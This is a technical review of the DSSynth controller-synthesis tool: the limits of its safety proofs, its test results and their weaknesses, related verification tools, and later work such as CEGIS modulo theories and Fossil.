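The constant-error problem is less clear. The underlying method comes from *Unbounded-Time Analysis of Guarded LTI Systems with Inputs by Abstract Acceleration* (Cattaruzza, Abate and colleagues, 2015), which uses the power-series formula only for constant inputs. It splits a varying input into a constant centre and a varying remainder, and bounds the effect of the remainder using the absolute values of the eigenvalues. For the factor −0.9, this gives the correct bound of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

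The CAV paper cites this method, but its printed formula is the version for constant inputs, which multiplies the sum of the powers of M by a single noise value. If the software uses the version for varying inputs, it also avoids this problem.

### Limits of the guarantee

Even after every repair, the safety proof covers the plant only at the sampling instants. If the controller measures a weight on a spring exactly once per oscillation, the weight appears motionless, however far it moves between measurements. The CAV paper leaves continuous time to future work.

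The proof also assumes a linear plant with known matrices. Interval arithmetic accounts for the computer's rounding of those matrices, but not for an engineer's uncertainty about a mass or a friction coefficient. The HSCC method allows for uncertain coefficients but proves only stability. The safety proof also does not account for outside disturbances such as a gust of wind.

The controller must also measure every state variable. Many real systems have fewer sensors than state variables and estimate the rest with an observer, a program that runs a model of the plant and corrects it with each measurement. The observer also makes rounding errors. Majumdar and colleagues accounted for these errors in a 2012 tool that searched for fixed-point controllers and observers with small long-run errors. In most of their examples, the implementation error fell by a factor of four or more compared with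 a standard design. Their tool is another exception to the HSCC paper's claim of novelty.

Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025) remove several of these limits in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, although they start from a finished controller. They prove properties of its C code without changing it. They describe the plant in ghost code, annotations that the proof tool reads and the compiler ignores, and look for an ellipsoid of states that the loop maps into itself, much as the pendulum loop maps its box into itself. Finding such an ellipsoid proves safety at all later sampling instants, without a completeness threshold.

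The proof tool, Frama-C, can prove only limited floating-point properties, such as that an output lies in a given interval, according to Kohlen et al. (2025) in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Khalife and colleagues therefore bound the rounding error and shrink the ellipsoid that the next state must reach, so that they can carry out the proof in exact arithmetic.

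One of their examples is a hovercraft with four thrusters and six state variables. The controller measures only the craft's position and heading, with errors of up to 0.2 metres and 1.5 degrees, and the model includes disturbing forces. The linear model has coefficients that vary with the heading, and it is accurate only while the heading stays within 30 degrees of its target. The ellipsoid bounds this deviation at 14.3 degrees, and Frama-C completed all 11 parts of the proof. The method handles an uncertain plant and incomplete measurements, but its guarantee, like DSSynth's, holds only at the sampling instants.

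## The DSSynth tool, its test results and later use of the method

An engineer who uses DSSynth sees none of this machinery. The toolbox puts the search and its checks behind one MATLAB command:

`synthesize(plant, intBits, fracBits, maxR, minR)`

The user defines the plant with MATLAB's commands for transfer functions or state-space models and passes it to the tool as the first argument. The next two arguments set the controller's number format, and the last two give the largest and smallest input values. MATLAB scripts write all this into a C program, and a synthesis module inside CBMC 5.8 searches for a controller. The scripts then read the result from a log file and convert it into a MATLAB model. A second version of the toolbox has a graphical interface and plots the control loop's response. In the toolbox paper, Abate and colleagues count 400 lines of MATLAB code, compared with about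 5,400 lines of C and 1,000 of C++ for the search and the checks.

The command has no separate argument for the bounds on the state, so a user cannot set the safety limit from MATLAB unless the input range also serves as that limit. The toolbox paper describes the controllers as both stable and safe, but the DSSynth home page mentions only stability.

The toolbox paper's main example is a small quadcopter drone:

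G(z) = −0.06875z²/(z² − 1.696z + 0.7089)

With the format (8,8) and a range from −1 to 1, DSSynth returns

C(z) = (−0.9983z² + 0.09587z + 0.1926)/(z² + 0.5665z + 0.75)

The closed loop is stable, and its largest root has an absolute value of about 0.86. But the drone model was already stable, with roots at 0.949 and 0.747, so a controller that always sends zero would also have met the specification. DSSynth's controller also doesn't bring the drone to its target. If the target changes by 1, the output settles at about 0.62. Stability doesn't require the output to reach the target, and Abate and colleagues leave performance requirements to future work.

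The state-space example on the home page is harder to solve by random guessing. The plant multiplies the command by 128, so each step of 1/256 in the first entry of K moves the loop's main eigenvalue by 0.5. That eigenvalue is 0.901 without control, and only four of the entry's 65,536 possible values (0, 1/256, 2/256 and 3/256) keep it between −1 and 1. The solver can instead derive the limits on the entry from Jury's conditions.

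### DSVerifier and Pessoa

DSVerifier checks finished controllers, such as those DSSynth produces. In the example in its *Documentation* (2015), the user writes the controller's numerator coefficients (1.561 and −1.485) and denominator coefficients (1 and −0.9) into a C file and adds the number format. DSVerifier covers more properties than DSSynth, including timing and limit cycles (oscillations sustained by rounding). The HSCC version of DSSynth uses DSVerifier to check candidate controllers. Abate and colleagues also planned to run DSSynth's controllers through DSVerifier's other checks.

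Pessoa generates controllers using a finite-state model of the plant. This lets it handle a wider range of requirements and produce more complicated controllers than u = −Kx, but the model grows quickly with the number of state variables. If a tool divides the range of each variable into 30 cells, a plant with two variables has 900 cells and a plant with five has 24.3 million. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* identifies this growth as Pessoa's likely weakness, but the group never ran Pessoa on its test plants.

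### Test results

The group reported four sets of tests. The medians cover successful runs only.

| Tests | Cases | Time limit | Solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSCC, stability only | 23 | 8 h (two-stage check), 24 h (intervals only) | 20 | 48 s |
| CAV, step-by-step algorithm | 10 | 1 h | 8 | 9.9 s |
| CAV, abstraction-based algorithm | 10 | 1 h | 9 | 1.4 s |
| ASE, toolbox | 18 | not given | 18 | 124 s |
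| Journal, fixed point | 19 | 5 h | 17 | 15.4 s |
| Journal, floating point | 19 | 5 h | 19 | 18.7 s |

In the HSCC paper, Abate and colleagues ran each case with both kinds of verifier and counted the faster time. The median was 48 seconds, and 13 of the 20 solved cases took less than a minute. Four took more than two hours, which raised the mean to about 42 minutes.

The run times are also hard to predict. DSSynth took 3.3 hours on one plant model with 4 fractional bits, 6 minutes with 8 and 2.4 hours with 12. On a related model, it took 19 minutes with 4 bits, found no controller with 8 and took 4.2 hours with 12. So an engineer whose run is still going after an hour can't tell whether a different number format would help.

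Four of the HSCC cases have uncertain plant coefficients, and DSSynth solved three of them. For the cruise control, uncertainty raised the two-stage verifier's time from 12 seconds to about four hours, while the verifier that used intervals throughout took only 52 seconds. It is unclear how much uncertainty the controllers tolerate, because the paper states only that no coefficient deviates by more than 0.5. If this case uses the plant from the paper's worked example, 0.0264/(z − 0.9998), the actual deviations must have been much smaller, because a deviation of 0.5 would allow a car that gains speed by itself and does not respond to the command, which no controller can stabilise.

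The CAV tests required safety as well as stability, with every state variable between −1 and 1 and the controller in the format (8,8). Between them, the two algorithms solved all ten plants. The abstraction-based algorithm was 4 to 23 times faster on six of the seven plants that both solved. On the seventh, a computer tape drive, it took 68 seconds against the other's 10, which made its total for the seven slightly longer, 74.9 seconds against 71.5. The paper nevertheless reports that the abstraction-based algorithm needs about 70 per cent of the other's time on average "in direct comparison". This figure probably compares each algorithm's average over all the plants it solved, and the two sets of plants differ.

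The CAV paper also gives two overall medians, 7.9 seconds in the introduction and 9.4 in the results. Only 9.4 matches the table, as the median of all 17 successful runs. Running both algorithms in parallel and taking whichever finished first would have given a median of 1.7 seconds.

There are no times for individual plants in the toolbox tests. The ASE paper gives a median of 124 seconds and averages of 35.5 seconds for state-space models and 123.6 seconds for transfer functions. The median may be the transfer-function average, rounded and mislabelled. Abate and colleagues give the same two averages in their conference slides, but no median. The slides also show that the toolbox plants had up to nine state variables, compared with up to four in the CAV tests and five in the journal tests.

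The journal tests compare fixed-point controllers with controllers in half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format. Two plants, a voltage regulator and a boiler's steam drum, were solvable only in floating point. Of the other 17, fixed point was faster for 13. Abate and colleagues explain that a floating-point search takes longer at any given sampling rate, but that fixed point often lacks the precision to control the plant at a slow rate and forces the tool to try faster ones. This may be why a helicopter model took 19 minutes in fixed point and under three in floating point. (The medians in the table above come from the paper's individual results. Its text gives 15.7 and 17.8 seconds, a difference too small to matter.)

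The journal version also lists each controller's completeness threshold, which is zero for seven of the 17 fixed-point controllers. Zero is correct for the two cruise controls, which each have one state variable. The other five plants have two or three state variables, so the flawed threshold described earlier may be too low for them.

### What the tests can show

In the tests, the method often found a controller for a small textbook plant within a minute. Several choices make these results look better than those an engineer should expect.

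Abate and colleagues tried several sampling rates for each plant in the CAV and journal tests and reported the fastest run. An engineer who doesn't know which rate will work also has to spend time on the failed attempts. The rates in the journal tests range from one to 10,000 samples per second, but neither paper gives the rate that produced each result.

The sampling rate matters because the proof covers only the sampling instants. Without control, the first state variable of the toolbox paper's pendulum changes sign from one sample to the next, so the controller measures the pendulum at most about twice per full swing.

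The journal table also leaves out plants that DSSynth could not solve in either arithmetic, so 19 out of 19 is not a success rate. Abate and colleagues disclose the omission and refer readers to the full set in their downloadable package. Results for the same plant are hard to compare between papers because the number of state variables can change. The inverted pendulum has four in the CAV paper and two in the journal version, while the car suspension goes from two to four.

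None of the four papers reports how often controllers for the test plants fail DSSynth's verifier when K is computed with a standard method and rounded to eight fractional bits. If most of these controllers passed, the verifier would be the valuable part of the tool, and the search would matter only for those that failed. The group also ran no other synthesis tool.

The group checked its controllers in MATLAB, outside its own model. For the toolbox, it plotted the loop's step response, computed the loop's roots or applied a norm test. MATLAB normally computes in double precision, so these checks do not test the controller's rounding, which is the reason for using DSSynth.

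Two of the three controllers printed in the toolbox paper do not even fit the stated format. The controller for a DC motor is

C(z) = (−0.3466796875z + 0.015625)/(−0.5z² + 0.19921875z)

The first coefficient of the DC motor controller is −355/1024, which requires 10 fractional bits, but the paper states 8 for all its tests. The drone controller's 0.9983 doesn't fit in 8 fractional bits either, as the nearest values are 0.9961 and 1. The controllers may come from runs in a finer format, such as the 11 fractional bits used for a DC servo motor in the HSCC tests. Rounding the DC motor coefficient to 8 bits would change it by less than one per cent and is probably harmless, but a proof for the printed controller would not apply to the rounded one.

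### The tool today

The toolbox looks dormant. Its home page lists three papers, all from 2017, and omits the later journal version. According to the page, the toolbox requires MATLAB 2016b or later on Linux and has command-line and graphical versions, both of which depend on the synthesis module from CBMC 5.8.

The CBMC developers have since released version 6.1, and the program won a test-of-time award in 2025. In an interview about the award, ETAPS (2025), a European group of software conferences, describes how developers store CBMC proofs next to their source code and rerun them after every change. If a proof fails, CBMC returns a concrete run that shows the fault. DSSynth's proposer uses the same kind of counterexample, but these developers make the repair themselves.

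Kroening's later synthesis program, fastsynth, has its own repository and includes CBMC. Fastsynth reads a standard file format for synthesis problems and has no special support for controllers.

### Finding constants faster

In 2018, Abate, David and three other DSSynth authors turned to a weakness of the search loop. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* gives the example of a program that must return a negative number if x is below 334,455 and zero otherwise. Suppose the search has already been narrowed to programs that compare x with some constant. The proposer tries 0, and the verifier returns x = 0 as a counterexample. The proposer then tries 1 and gets x = 1. Each counterexample rules out only one constant, so the loop may need more than 300,000 rounds.

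Their remedy is to have the verifier check a whole form of program when a candidate fails. The verifier replaces the candidate's constants with unknowns and uses a solver to check whether any values would make the program correct for every input. If such values exist, the search ends. If not, the proposer discards every program of that form.

The group tested this method on 80 synthesis problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. The best version solved 56, the ordinary loop solved 35, and CVC4, a leading solver, solved 30. Most of the gain came from problems that needed unusual constants. CVC4 was much faster on the problems it solved, and it did better on problems that needed long programs with many comparisons.

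None of the 80 problems was a controller, although a controller's gain matrix, K, consists entirely of constants. The new method would probably help less with controllers. Their form, u = −Kx, is fixed from the start, so the solver would have to find a K that works for all starting states in one step, which is the problem the loop was meant to break up. The ordinary loop also works better on controllers than on the comparison program, because one bad starting state usually rules out many values of K.

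In her Oxford thesis, *Synthesis without Syntactic Templates*, Polgreen (2019) reused the controller problems as test cases, adding them to a collection for measuring general synthesis programs. She also compared two ways of translating such problems into formulas, and reports that the developers of CVC4 built a variant of the 2018 method into their solver.

Abate returned to control problems with Fossil, which he and other colleagues released in 2021. Fossil searches for a certificate, a function that proves something about a system without following its paths. A Lyapunov function, for example, is a quantity like energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. In Fossil, a small neural network trained on sample states proposes the function. A solver then searches for a state where the function breaks the required conditions, and Fossil adds any such state to the training data.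 DSSynth uses the same loop, but Fossil also handles nonlinear systems, and a 2024 version can train a controller along with the certificate. Fossil's proofs treat the controller as a function on real numbers, so they do not cover the rounding on a chip.
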